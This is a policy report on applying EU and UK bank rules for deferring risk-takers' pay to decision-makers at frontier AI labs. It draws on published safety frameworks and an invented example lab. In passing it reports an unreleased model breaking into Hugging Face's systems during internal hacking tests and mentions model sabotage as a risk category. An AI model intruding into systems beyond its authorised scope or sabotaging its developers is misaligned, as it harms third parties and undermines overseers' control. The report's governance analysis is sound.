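# Applying the bank material-risk-taker test to AI lab researchers and engineers

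## Why banks must defer the pay of some staff

Each bank in the European Union and the United Kingdom must list the staff whose work materially affects its risk. These people are called material risk takers in the UK and identified staff in EU law. The bank must hold back part of their bonuses for several years, and it can cut the unpaid part if the decisions behind a bonus turn out badly in that time. The rules mainly target variable pay, which depends on performance or other conditions and includes bonuses and many share awards. They are much lighter on salary because variable pay is the part that can drive excessive risk-taking, as the UK's two bank regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explained in *Remuneration reform* (2024).

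### Bonuses before 2008

The rules grew out of the financial crisis that began in 2007. In *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), the Financial Stability Forum, a group of national financial authorities, compared two imaginary employees who earn their bank the same profit in a year. One is a trader who closes every position by the evening, so the bank can lose money only during the day. The other arranges long-term loans that stay on the bank's books. The bank collects the fees at once, but it can lose money at any point in the life of the loan. The flaw in many pay systems of the time was that they would have rewarded both employees equally.

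Bonuses also rose more easily than they fell. Even when a firm lost money, most employees at most firms still collected a large part of their boom-year bonus. Managers gave little or nothing mainly to employees who did worse than competitors, and one way to keep up with competitors was to take on a risk of rare but very large losses. Many banks paid part of the bonus in shares, which lose value if the firm does badly. But staff below the top executives tended to think their own work had almost no effect on the share price, and they concentrated on the cash.

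The Swiss bank UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities tied to American mortgages. Its largest single source of loss was "super senior" slices of repackaged mortgage debt, the slices that take losses last. They had the top credit rating and yielded very little, but UBS lent to its trading desks on the same favourable terms whatever they bought, so a desk could still earn a small margin on them. UBS held $50 billion of them when the crisis broke. It later told its shareholders that its pay structure gave staff "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", as quoted by Lanka Business Online.

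The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) reported no evidence that managers had knowingly taken on incalculable risks just to earn a higher bonus. The people who built the positions believed they were safe. This weakens the popular view that bankers gambled for bonuses, and leaves the explanation that pay rewarded the current year's profit and gave nobody much reason to ask what the slices would be worth in a bad year. For the industry as a whole, the Forum cited surveys in which over 80 per cent of market participants thought pay had helped the risks to build up, and added that few thought it the only cause.

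### From principles to law

JD Supra's *Financial Sector Remuneration in the UK* reports that in November 2008 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, resolved that financial firms should avoid pay schemes that reward short-term gains from imprudent risks. Under the principles the Financial Stability Forum issued in April 2009, a bank's board should adjust pay for the risks an employee takes, reduce or cancel bonuses when results are poor, and spread payment over the period in which the risks can come to light. The Forum doubted that banks would do this by themselves, because a bank that acted alone would lose staff to its rivals. Supervisors in many countries therefore had to press for the change at the same time.

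The Forum became the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that same month, and in September the FSB (2009) issued implementation standards with specific figures for the principles. The FSB's *Thematic Review on Compensation* (2010) includes the standards as an annex. Under them, a bank should defer a substantial part of variable pay, "such as 40 to 60 percent", for at least three years for senior executives and other employees whose actions have a material impact on the firm's risk. The share should be higher for the most senior and best paid. More than half of variable pay should be in shares or similar instruments.

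The FSB has no legal power to impose its standards, so each country had to turn them into its own rules. The EU did so by amending its Capital Requirements Directive, a law on the financial soundness of banks. The UK, then a member state, carried the EU requirements into its regulators' rulebooks and added domestic policies. Since leaving the EU, it has kept the structure and eased some of the terms, most recently in October 2025.

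### One trader's bonus

Suppose a trader buys a batch of long-term loans for a bank in 2021. The fees make it a good year, and in January 2022 the bank awards the trader a bonus of £500,000. In mid-2024 the borrowers default, and the bank loses far more than it earned in fees. Without special rules, the trader would already have received the whole bonus and would keep it.

Under deferral, a bank holds back part of the variable pay and releases it over several years. In this example, the bank pays £300,000 at once and holds back £200,000, or 40 per cent, to release in four yearly instalments of £50,000 from January 2023. By the time the loans fail, the trader has received the first payment and two instalments, £400,000 in total, and the bank still holds £100,000. The bank can cancel some or all of that £100,000 before releasing it, which is called malus. It can also demand back some of the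 £400,000, which is called clawback.

Malus is easier to use in practice than clawback. The FSB's *Legal and regulatory challenges to the use of compensation tools* (2024) drew on a survey of financial authorities, only three of which reported serious difficulty with malus. It identifies clawback as the hardest tool to use. Labour law in some countries forbids employers to reclaim pay, cases can take years, and firms at an FSB workshop broadly agreed that clawback is overrated. Much of the practical value of deferral is therefore that the bank still holds the money. Malus also works only if the board is willing to use it. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had known weaknesses in its risk management, but its pay committee did not cut bonuses because it feared executives would leave.

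The length of the deferral matters as much as the size of the deferred share. Had the loans failed in 2027, the bank would already have paid the last instalment and could only have used clawback. The PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025) set the current UK minimum of four years, relying on an internal analysis of how long bad outcomes take to surface after the decisions that caused them. In recent years, 70 per cent had surfaced within four years and fewer than half within three, so a four-year deferral ends too soon for almost a third of them.

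Deferral differs from the vesting of shares, which is common at technology companies. Shares vest when they become the employee's own, often in stages over several years. Under an ordinary vesting schedule, as the Financial Stability Forum pointed out, employees forfeit unvested shares only if they leave, so a bad decision costs them money only if it lowers the share price. In December 2025 OpenAI loosened even the requirement to stay, telling staff that it was dropping its six-month minimum wait before shares vest, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025).

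### Why only some staff

A payroll clerk cannot cause a bank to fail, so deferring the clerk's bonus would add cost without making the bank safer. Regulators are also concerned about cost. Banks have complained to them about how many staff the rules cover and how the rules affect hiring, and one aim of the recent UK reform was to cover fewer staff.

Countries have differed on which staff their pay rules should cover. When the FSB compared countries in 2010, it found that most covered at least senior management, material risk takers and staff with important control functions, such as risk managers, who check risks independently of the business. Argentina, the Netherlands and the UK also covered everyone with significant variable pay. Switzerland covered all employees, with stricter terms for those who were more senior or carried more risk. Some countries also covered groups of employees who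 could take a material risk together but not individually.

A bank therefore has to identify its risk takers before it can apply the other rules, and it has some reason to keep the list short. Regulators set two kinds of criteria. The role test is based on a person's post or authority, such as a seat on the board or the power to commit the bank to large loans. The pay test is based on how much a person earns, and can identify people whose influence does not show in their job title.

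### Whose losses count

In the example so far, the bank loses its own money. Other people can lose too, and owning shares does nothing to make an employee care about their losses. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann argue in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* that bank executives who hold shares expect to take part in any gains but do not bear the losses that fall on bondholders, depositors and taxpayers. This problem is separate from that of short-term bonuses. Bebchuk (2009) argued that it would remain even if executives' pay fully matched the interests of long-term shareholders.

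Suppose a bank holds £100 of assets, funded by £5 from shareholders and £95 from depositors. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining £10 or losing £12. The bet loses £1 on average, but it benefits the shareholders because they can lose only their £5. If it fails, the depositors, or the government that insures them, lose the other £7. On average, the shareholders gain £2.50 (half of £10 minus half of £5) and everyone else loses £3.50 (half of £7). An executive whose pay perfectly tracks the shareholders' interest, over any length of time, would therefore take the bet.

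Bebchuk (2010) concluded from this, in *Why Bankers’ Pay is the Government’s Business*, that regulators should limit pay structures that reward excessive risk while leaving the amount of pay alone. Mark Calabria, who debated him, preferred to abolish the government guarantees that shift losses to the public, and doubted that regulators knew enough to set pay. Bebchuk answered that the guarantees would remain, and that limiting pay structures requires no more information than the limits regulators already set on lending and capital.

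Bank pay rules protect outsiders indirectly, by keeping the bank sound so that it does not fail and leave them to cover its losses. The main worry about AI is harm to outsiders that may never show up in the company's accounts. A company could release a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers and still have its most profitable year. The 2009 standards call for cuts to deferred pay when the firm or the business line does badly, which would not have happened in this case. UK rules also allow cuts for misconduct and for failures of risk management. These grounds transfer better to AI companies because neither depends on the company losing money.

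Lawsuits could in principle make the company bear the outsiders' losses. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argued in *Catastrophic Liability* that lawsuits would not work well against many AI labs, because the labs are so opaque about their testing and governance that it is hard to establish who is liable when harm occurs.

### The same question at AI labs

Here, an AI lab means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its few critical decisions are whether to commit computing power to training a large model, whether to make a model available inside or outside the company, and whether the model's risks have been tested and reduced enough to proceed. If a small number of people make these decisions, and the harm may appear late and fall on others, the case for deferring part of their pay looks much like the case for deferring bankers' pay. The question is whether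 a rule could identify those people.

There is little direct evidence that incentives at AI labs work against safety, but two papers argue that they probably do. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that market incentives will probably push developers to spend too little on safety, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. Both claims are inferences from the market the companies work in, and neither is comparable to a supervisor's inquiry into an actual loss.

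A few searches of the web, preprints and news found no published proposal to apply the bank test to AI lab staff, though one may exist. People have proposed borrowing other parts of financial regulation. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, covered a plan, reportedly developed with the help of the US Treasury secretary, for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a similar body that could require expert testing before release. In the UK, a parliamentary committee has asked for guidance on when senior managers are personally accountable for harm from AI, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard described the request as concerning financial firms that use AI.

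The closest idea about pay is in a short post by Adam Scholl from September 2024, *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*. Scholl observed that nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in shares, which would probably fall in value if the company stopped releasing models. The people responsible for warning of danger therefore stand to lose a great deal by doing so. Scholl proposed paying them in cash. This is much closer to the FSB's rule for control functions, whose pay should not depend on the business they check, than to its rule for risk takers. Risk takers should receive more than half of their variable pay in shares, which is nearly the reverse of Scholl's proposal.

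One commenter relayed the objection that an evaluator who owns shares and still calls for a halt sends a more convincing signal, because the evaluator stands to lose money. The commenter still favoured cash. One reader estimated that replacing the shares of a thousand mid-level staff with cash would cost a company roughly $600 million more a year. Someone replied that only a small fraction of those staff work on evaluations. The next reply was that the company would then have to define very clearly who is responsible for the risk evaluations and who decides whether to go ahead.

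## Who decides at AI labs, and how they are paid

AI labs describe who makes some of their riskiest decisions in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they assess and respond to severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are most specific about public release and vaguer about internal use, and they name nobody who must approve the start of a training run.

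### Releases to the public

At OpenAI the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision on a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group first reviews the model's test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive can reject the recommendation or decide without the group. The board of directors can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has resolved any safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris.

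The advisory group makes some decisions itself. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides, and a model that is not covered needs no review under the framework. The group also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and which OpenAI uses to set its danger thresholds. The chair can make any final decision on the group's behalf. However, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the chair and members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. An adviser who keeps recommending against releases therefore depends on the person whose plans they are holding up for reappointment.

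Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether plans that depend on it can go ahead. They do this when they approve a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. The officer must also separately approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions about individual models. The policy does not define "relevant", so outsiders cannot tell which releases need the officer's approval.

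Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to protect the company's public purpose, normally hear about a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. The trust also has indirect power because it can generally elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public. The founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

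Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. In February 2025, it announced that an "appropriate corporate governance body" would review a safety case before the general release of certain models, but did not identify the body (Google DeepMind, 2025). A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a new section on governance, but an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. A regulator that wanted names would probably have to ask the company who sits on its committees.

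Job titles would also be an unreliable basis for such a list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. If a pay rule listed that post by name, a reorganisation could take its holder off the list while somebody else did the same work. A rule that described the post's powers would cover whoever took them over.

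### Use inside the company

A model can cause harm before anyone approves its release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing of the model's hacking abilities. A pay rule that covered only the people who approve public releases would have missed whoever was responsible for that test.

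OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers some models that never leave the company, mainly agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that are substantially more capable than earlier systems. The chief executive makes the final decision on these, as on public releases. It is less clear who decides on other internal models. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model whose remaining risks are acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the document does not identify the approver and refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of OpenAI's decision-making.

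At Anthropic, some reviews of internal use come after the model is already in use. If the company starts using a powerful model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The company must also publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. One of these kinds is sabotage by a model that pursues its own goals. The Responsible Scaling Officer may well have approved the internal use beforehand, but Anthropic's policy does not clearly require this.

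In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it was extending its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach a critical level of ability in AI research. It had previously described these reviews as a step before external launches. It reasoned that large-scale internal use of such models can also pose a risk.

### Training runs

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI pointed to the recent Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*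 on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. The advisory group judges whether a model has reached that level, and the chief executive makes the final decisions, so the people who control releases probably control a halt too. But the framework does not name anyone who must agree before a training run starts. The closest provision is a commitment to test a model partway through development if forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, and the new version could fill this gap.

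GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version commits it to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research, or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The decision to pause now depends less on a fixed condition and more on judgement, so it matters more who makes it. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant "model development" decisions, a phrase broad enough to include training, but the policy has no step requiring anyone to seek approval before starting a training run.

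Someone at each company must still decide how to use the computers, perhaps the chief executive, a committee that divides up computing power, or a research lead with a computing budget. The published documents of OpenAI and Anthropic do not show who. A supervisor could find out from internal records, such as approvals for large blocks of computing time, but a list of risk-takers based on the safety frameworks alone would probably leave out some of the people who launch runs.

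### Pay in shares

Staff at AI labs usually receive a salary and shares. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees generally have to wait until the company arranges a sale to investors or lists on a stock exchange. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list on Nasdaq. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reported that the company was weighing an unconventional arrangement for staff to sell their shares. The timing of a sale determines how long employees are exposed to the share price.

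A few searches found no 2025 or 2026 figures for salaries, share awards or staff share sales at AI labs, though some have probably appeared. The closest figure found is the reader's 2024 estimate in the discussion of Adam Scholl's post, which works out at about $600,000 in shares a year for each mid-level employee, before salary. It is a guess, and shows only the order of magnitude that one person following the industry had in mind.

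An example shows how large the conflict of interest that Scholl described could be. Suppose a reviewer has a salary of €300,000 and holds €2 million of the employer's shares. The reviewer thinks a new model may be dangerous, and that stopping its release would lower the share price by 10 per cent. The reviewer would then expect to lose €200,000, or eight months' salary, by stopping it.

The shares also give the reviewer some reason to be careful, because a disaster would reduce their value. Suppose severe harm from the model would cut the share price by 40 per cent, costing the reviewer €800,000. A reviewer who considered only the value of the shares would do better to release the model whenever the chance of severe harm was below 25 per cent, the point at which the expected loss of €200,000 equals the gain from release. In OpenAI's framework, severe harm means that thousands of people die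 or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. A one-in-four chance of that is far more than the public would knowingly accept.

The result depends on how much of the harm the company bears. If the victims are outsiders who cannot recover their losses, the share price might fall by only 10 per cent after a disaster. The reviewer would then lose as much by stopping the release as by allowing a disaster, and would have no financial reason to stop it unless the disaster was certain. The bank example has the same gap between shareholders and outsiders, who in that case are the depositors.

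These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller. A delay of a few weeks may hardly move the share price. Reviewers also care about their reputations and other people's lives, and some joined a lab because they were worried about safety. One adviser among six will often not change the outcome, which lowers the expected cost of an honest warning. This does not apply to a chief executive who decides alone. The conflict is likely to be strongest for whoever makes the final decision, who will often also be one of the largest shareholders.

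Scholl's cash pay would remove both the €200,000 cost of stopping the release and the €800,000 cost of a disaster. Banks' malus would instead raise the cost of a disaster. If the reviewer's employer still held all €2 million and could cancel it after a disaster, the reviewer would be better off financially releasing the model only when the chance of severe harm was below 10 per cent. That is an improvement on 25 per cent, but it still leaves a large risk, and it assumes that the employer would cancel the whole amount.

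Anthropic already guards against this conflict, but only for people outside the company. Organisations that review its Risk Reports must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the same applies to the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting line. Its S-1 describes the members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested". Anthropic's policy sets no such condition for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the ordinary decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not restrict the shares that members of the Safety Advisory Group may hold. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees, who have money at stake, can together overrule the trust.

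A company could reasonably reply that it cannot operate if its executives own no shares. Founders own shares because they founded the company, and paying every senior employee the same value in cash would be expensive. This is a good argument against banning shares for everyone who makes decisions, but a weaker one against banning them for staff who only assess risk, because there are few such staff.

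### The example lab

To compare the rules on the same staff, this report uses an invented lab with 5,000 employees. Fifty of them, or 1 per cent, make or directly shape the decisions on training, release and safety. Twenty of these are directors or senior managers and the other 30 are not, so each person appears only once in the table.

| Group | People | Role in the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Directors and senior managers | 20 | Run the company and oversee its risks |
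| Training committee | 4 | Vote on training runs that need the committee's approval |
| Release committee | 4 | Vote on making models available |
| Safety advisory group | 6 | Recommend whether to proceed, without a vote |
| Heads of functions such as security and legal | 4 | Lead functions that the decisions depend on |
| Research leads | 12 | Can each launch a large run alone |
| **Total** | **50** | |

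The example lab's safety advisory group works much like OpenAI's, and its heads of functions correspond to posts such as OpenAI's Chief Information Security Officer and General Counsel. Its two committees are less typical, because the lab gives votes to eight people below senior management, while OpenAI and Anthropic give the final decision to one or two executives. A rule that counts only people with a vote would therefore identify more staff at the example lab than at a company where the chief executive decides alone.

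The 12 research leads are the most speculative part of the example. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose in their frameworks whether any individual researcher can launch a large training run, and a real lab may have no such researchers or many more than 12. The example includes them because they are a difficult case for any rule based on seniority. They sit on no committee and may manage only a few colleagues, yet each can commit the lab to training a model that turns out to be dangerous.

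The example assumes that 1,500 of the lab's staff, or 30 per cent, earned more than €750,000 last year, and that 900 of those earned more than €1 million. Both amounts appear in the EU's test for banks. The pay levels do not come from any company's payroll, but the commenter's estimate allows a rough check. Shares worth $600,000 and a salary of $300,000 would give a mid-level employee $900,000, or €750,000 at $1.20 to the euro. An ordinary mid-level employee would then be right at the lower threshold, so it is plausible that 30 per cent of staff earn more than that. The salary and the exchange rate are also assumptions, and a different figure for either would move many people across the threshold.

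The main difficulty would remain even if the pay figures were far off. Even if all 50 decision-makers earned more than €750,000, the other 1,450 people above that line would have no direct part in the decisions. If only 150 people were above the line, a tenth of the assumed number, there would still be at least two with no direct part in the decisions for every one who had one. High pay at a bank may be a useful sign that someone takes large risks, but at the example lab it mostly reflects what the company has to pay for scarce technical skills and the value of its shares.

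## The EU test for banks and investment firms

EU law presumes that a bank's highest-paid staff influence its risk unless the bank shows otherwise. It also identifies risk takers by their posts and powers, an approach more promising for an AI lab. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), usually called the Capital Requirements Directive, names certain risk takers and sets the terms of their pay. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/923* (2021) adds detailed criteria for finding the others. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking agency, drafted those criteria.

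Being on the list changes how a bank may pay someone. Suppose a risk taker has a salary of €300,000 and variable pay of €600,000. The bank must defer at least 40 per cent of the variable pay, here €240,000, for at least four to five years. If the variable pay is particularly high, it must defer at least 60 per cent. At least half of the variable pay must be in shares or similar instruments. Variable pay cannot exceed fixed pay, or twice fixed pay if shareholders agree, so €600,000 is the most variable pay this person could receive, and only with shareholder agreement. The deferral and share rules do not apply to someone whose variable pay is at most €50,000 and at most a third of their total pay.

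### Staff the directive names

Article 92(3) of the directive puts every member of the management body on the list, including non-executive directors, who only oversee the others. It also includes every senior manager. A 2024 amendment defines senior managers as people who run the institution day to day and answer directly to the management body without sitting on it (EU Monitor, *Amendments to Directive 2013/36/EU*, 2024). All 20 directors and senior managers at the example lab would be on the list.

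The directive also covers staff who manage a control function or a "material business unit". A business unit is material if the bank allocates at least 2 per cent of its internal capital to it. Internal capital is the capital the bank thinks it needs to cover its risks. A unit is also material if the bank judges that it materially affects that capital, or if it is a core business line. The manager must head the unit and answer directly to the management body, one of its members or senior management. In a large bank, heads of units one level down also count.

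The directive's remaining criterion covers people who earn at least €500,000, and at least as much as the average director or senior manager, if their work significantly affects the risk of a material business unit. To judge that effect, the bank considers factors such as the unit's risk limits and the person's duties and authority.

### The role test

Article 5 of the regulation adds people to the list of material risk-takers based on what they do. Anyone who meets one of its criteria is included, and the bank cannot apply to remove them.

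Some criteria depend only on the post a person holds. They cover the heads of ten support functions, including legal affairs, finance, human resources, information technology and information security. The Commission reasoned that these people's decisions could expose the whole bank to operational and other risks, even though they neither trade nor lend. The test also covers managers responsible for one of the banking risks in the directive, such as credit, market, liquidity or operational risk, and voting members of any committee that manages one of those risks.

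For lending, the test covers anyone who can take, approve or veto a single credit exposure of at least 0.5 per cent of the bank's core capital and at least €5 million. A credit exposure is broadly the amount the bank could lose if a borrower failed to pay, and core capital is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. The threshold for a bank with €10 billion of core capital is €50 million. At a bank with €400 million, 0.5 per cent would be only €2 million, so the €5 million minimum applies. If a committee makes the decision, the test covers all its voting members.

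The criterion for trading is similar. For banks that use their own risk models, the threshold is 5 per cent of their value-at-risk limit, which caps the loss they estimate they will exceed only one time in a hundred. For other banks, it is 0.5 per cent of core capital, measured against the capital they must hold for market risk. Banks with small trading books are exempt.

A bank cannot avoid the test by spreading authority over many people. If nine loan officers can each commit the €10 billion bank to €6 million, none reaches the €50 million limit. Their combined authority is €54 million, however, so their manager goes on the list instead of them.

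The final criterion covers anyone who can approve or veto the introduction of a new product, alone or as a voting member of a committee. It has no monetary threshold and does not mention capital, so it is the easiest criterion to apply to an AI lab.

### The role test at the example lab

Read literally, the directive and the role test cover 28 of the 50 people who make or shape the example lab's critical decisions.

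| Group | People | On the list | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and senior managers | 20 | 20 | The directive names them |
| Heads of functions such as security and legal | 4 | 4 | Their functions are among the ten in Article 5 |
| Release committee | 4 | 4 | They vote on new products |
| Training committee | 4 | 0 | A training run is not a loan, a trade or a new product |
| Safety advisory group | 6 | 0 | They recommend but cannot approve or veto |
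| Research leads | 12 | 0 | They have no post or power that Article 5 covers |
| **Total** | **50** | **28** | |

The four members of the training committee may well vote on spending more than €50 million, the size of the loan in the bank example. But buying computing time is not lending or trading, and a model that nobody has trained yet is hard to call a new product.

A supervisor could try to reach them through operational risk. Under the directive, this includes rare events with severe consequences, which roughly describes the main worry about AI. It also includes "model risk", but in banking that means losses from decisions based on faulty internal models, such as one that misjudges borrowers. If the supervisor accepted that the training committee manages operational risk, its four voting members would join the list, bringing the total to 32. The supervisor would still be assessing only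 the lab's own potential losses from a bad training run, not the harm to others.

The six safety advisers are not on the list because they have no vote on the release. But the regulation leaves the definition of a control function open, so a group that assesses risks independently of the product teams might qualify. If it did, and its chair answered directly to senior management or the board, the chair would be on the list as head of the function, but the other five advisers would not.

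The four release voters are less certain to qualify than the table suggests, because the regulation does not define a new product and a lab could describe a model as an update to an existing one. Internal use or testing, as in the Hugging Face incident, would probably not count as a new product.

At OpenAI, the new-product criterion would add few people, because the chief executive makes the final decision and is already on the list. It would add anyone to whom the chief executive delegated that decision. At Anthropic, it would probably add the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant deployment decisions, unless that officer was already on the list as a senior manager.

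### Research teams as business units

If each of the 12 research leads headed a material business unit, they would be on the list under the directive, and the total would rise from 28 to 40. Only the training committee and the safety advisory group would still be missing.

A lab has no internal capital in the banking sense, so the 2 per cent threshold cannot be applied to it. The better argument is that a research team is a core business line, the EU term for activities that supply a material part of a firm's revenue, profit or franchise value. The team that trains a lab's main model would be a strong candidate, since almost everything the lab sells depends on that model. A team doing early experiments would be a weaker candidate, although its next large run might be more dangerous.

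The argument also fails for anyone who does not head a unit. A researcher who could launch a large run but managed nobody would stay off the list, while the head of human resources would be on it. The regulation avoids this problem for lending and trading by testing what a person can commit the bank to, but it has no equivalent test for computing power.

### The pay test

Article 6 adds anyone who received total pay of at least €750,000 in or for the previous financial year. In a bank with more than 1,000 staff, it also adds the highest-paid 0.3 per cent, rounded up to a whole person. A bank with 2,100 staff would add its seven best-paid employees even if none of them earned €750,000.

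The European Commission justified the test by reasoning that pay depends on a person's contribution to the bank's business goals, and that this contribution is connected to the bank's risk. Pay above the threshold creates a "strong presumption" of material influence. The directive's own pay criterion requires both high pay and influence, but under the regulation high pay is enough unless the bank proves the influence is absent.

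At the example lab, this puts all 1,500 people paid more than €750,000 on the list. The top 0.3 per cent is 15 people, who are presumably already among the 1,500. If all 50 decision-makers are paid that much, the list now includes the 22 whom the role test missed, along with 1,450 people who are not decision-makers.

### Exclusions

A bank can apply to exclude someone who counts as a material risk-taker only because of their pay. It must show either that the person works only in a business unit that is not material, or that their work has no significant effect on the risk of a material unit. The supervisor must approve the exclusion in advance, and the bank must keep a record of its assessment.

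For staff paid €1 million or more, the supervisor may approve an exclusion only in "exceptional circumstances", and must inform the EBA first. The regulation defines these as situations that are unusual and very infrequent, or far beyond what is usual. They must also relate to the individual staff member, so a bank cannot rely on an argument about a whole department.

To reduce its list to the people whom the role test covers, the example lab would need exclusions for at least 1,472 people (1,500 minus 28), or 1,450 if it wanted to keep all 50 decision-makers. Exclusions can apply to categories of staff, so the lab might exclude the 600 people paid between €750,000 and €1 million with a few applications. It would have to argue the remaining cases individually.

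Most exclusions for people paid above €1 million would fail on a literal reading of the regulation. At least 850 of the 900 people above that threshold have no direct part in the decisions, and a situation that applies to 17 per cent of the workforce is neither unusual nor very infrequent. The lab could reply that a highly paid engineer without authority is unusual by banking standards, since the regulation does not specify which comparison applies. That might work for the first few engineers, but it would be hard to repeat several hundred times. If the supervisor approved every exclusion below €1 million and none above it, between 900 and 928 people would stay on the list, depending on how many of the 28 earn less than €1 million.

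Classifying research teams as material business units would make the exclusions even harder to obtain. The lab could no longer argue that its researchers work outside any material unit, so it would have to show for each person or category that their work has no significant effect on the unit's risk.

The procedure could also remove the wrong people. Suppose the lab applied to exclude a safety adviser who earned €900,000 but had no management role, no approval authority and no power over loans or trades. A supervisor who applied the bank criteria literally would have little reason to refuse.

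### Share awards

The pay test depends heavily on how a lab counts its share awards. Under Article 7, a bank values awarded but unpaid variable pay at the date of the award and ignores any later cuts through malus or clawback. It uses pre-tax amounts and converts them to full-time pay, so a person who earns €400,000 for working half time counts as earning €800,000.

Suppose a lab hires an engineer on a salary of €300,000, with shares worth €2.4 million that vest over four years. If the shares are variable pay, the whole award counts in the year the lab makes it. The engineer's pay for that year is €2.7 million, far above the level at which supervisors approve exclusions only in exceptional circumstances. In each of the next three years it is €300,000, and the pay test does not apply. If the lab instead awarded the same €2.4 million in four yearly grants of €600,000, the engineer's pay would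 be €900,000 each year, and the engineer would be on the list for all four years unless the supervisor approved an exclusion.

Large joining awards could also distort who falls in the top 0.3 per cent. The 15 best-paid people at the example lab in any year might mostly be recent recruits, who have had the least time to acquire authority.

The value is fixed at the award date, so later changes in the share price do not count. An early employee who received shares worth €100,000, now worth €10 million, is treated as having received €100,000, and only in the year of the award. This person could lose far more from a delayed release than the new engineer, but the pay test might miss them. The conflict of interest Adam Scholl described comes from the shares a person holds now, which Article 7 does not measure.

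The regulation lets a bank count either the variable pay it awarded during the previous year or the variable pay it awarded for that year's work, even if it made the award a few months later. The European Commission recognised that variable pay can include awards based on performance over several years. This description fits a bank's long-term bonus plan, where the employee must meet targets, better than it fits technology company shares that vest simply because the employee stays.

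Such shares may not even count as variable pay. Better Regulation's *Categories of remuneration* (2021) reproduces the EBA's guidelines, under which all pay is either fixed or variable. The directive describes fixed pay as mainly reflecting experience and responsibility, and variable pay as reflecting performance. A lab could argue that a joining award with no performance conditions is closer to fixed pay. If the supervisor agreed, the deferral rules would not apply to the award; otherwise, it might break the directive's rule that only new staff can receive guaranteed variable pay, and only in their first year. Most labs would probably have to redesign their share awards to comply.

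### How many people firms identify

EU banks identify a much smaller share of their staff as material risk takers than the literal test would at the example lab. In the EBA's data for 2023, a sample of institutions, mostly banks, had identified 1.73 per cent of their staff, while investment firms had identified 13.58 per cent. Larger firms identified smaller shares. At the example lab, these percentages would amount to about 87 and 679 people. The literal test would identify at least 900, even after every exclusion that seems likely.

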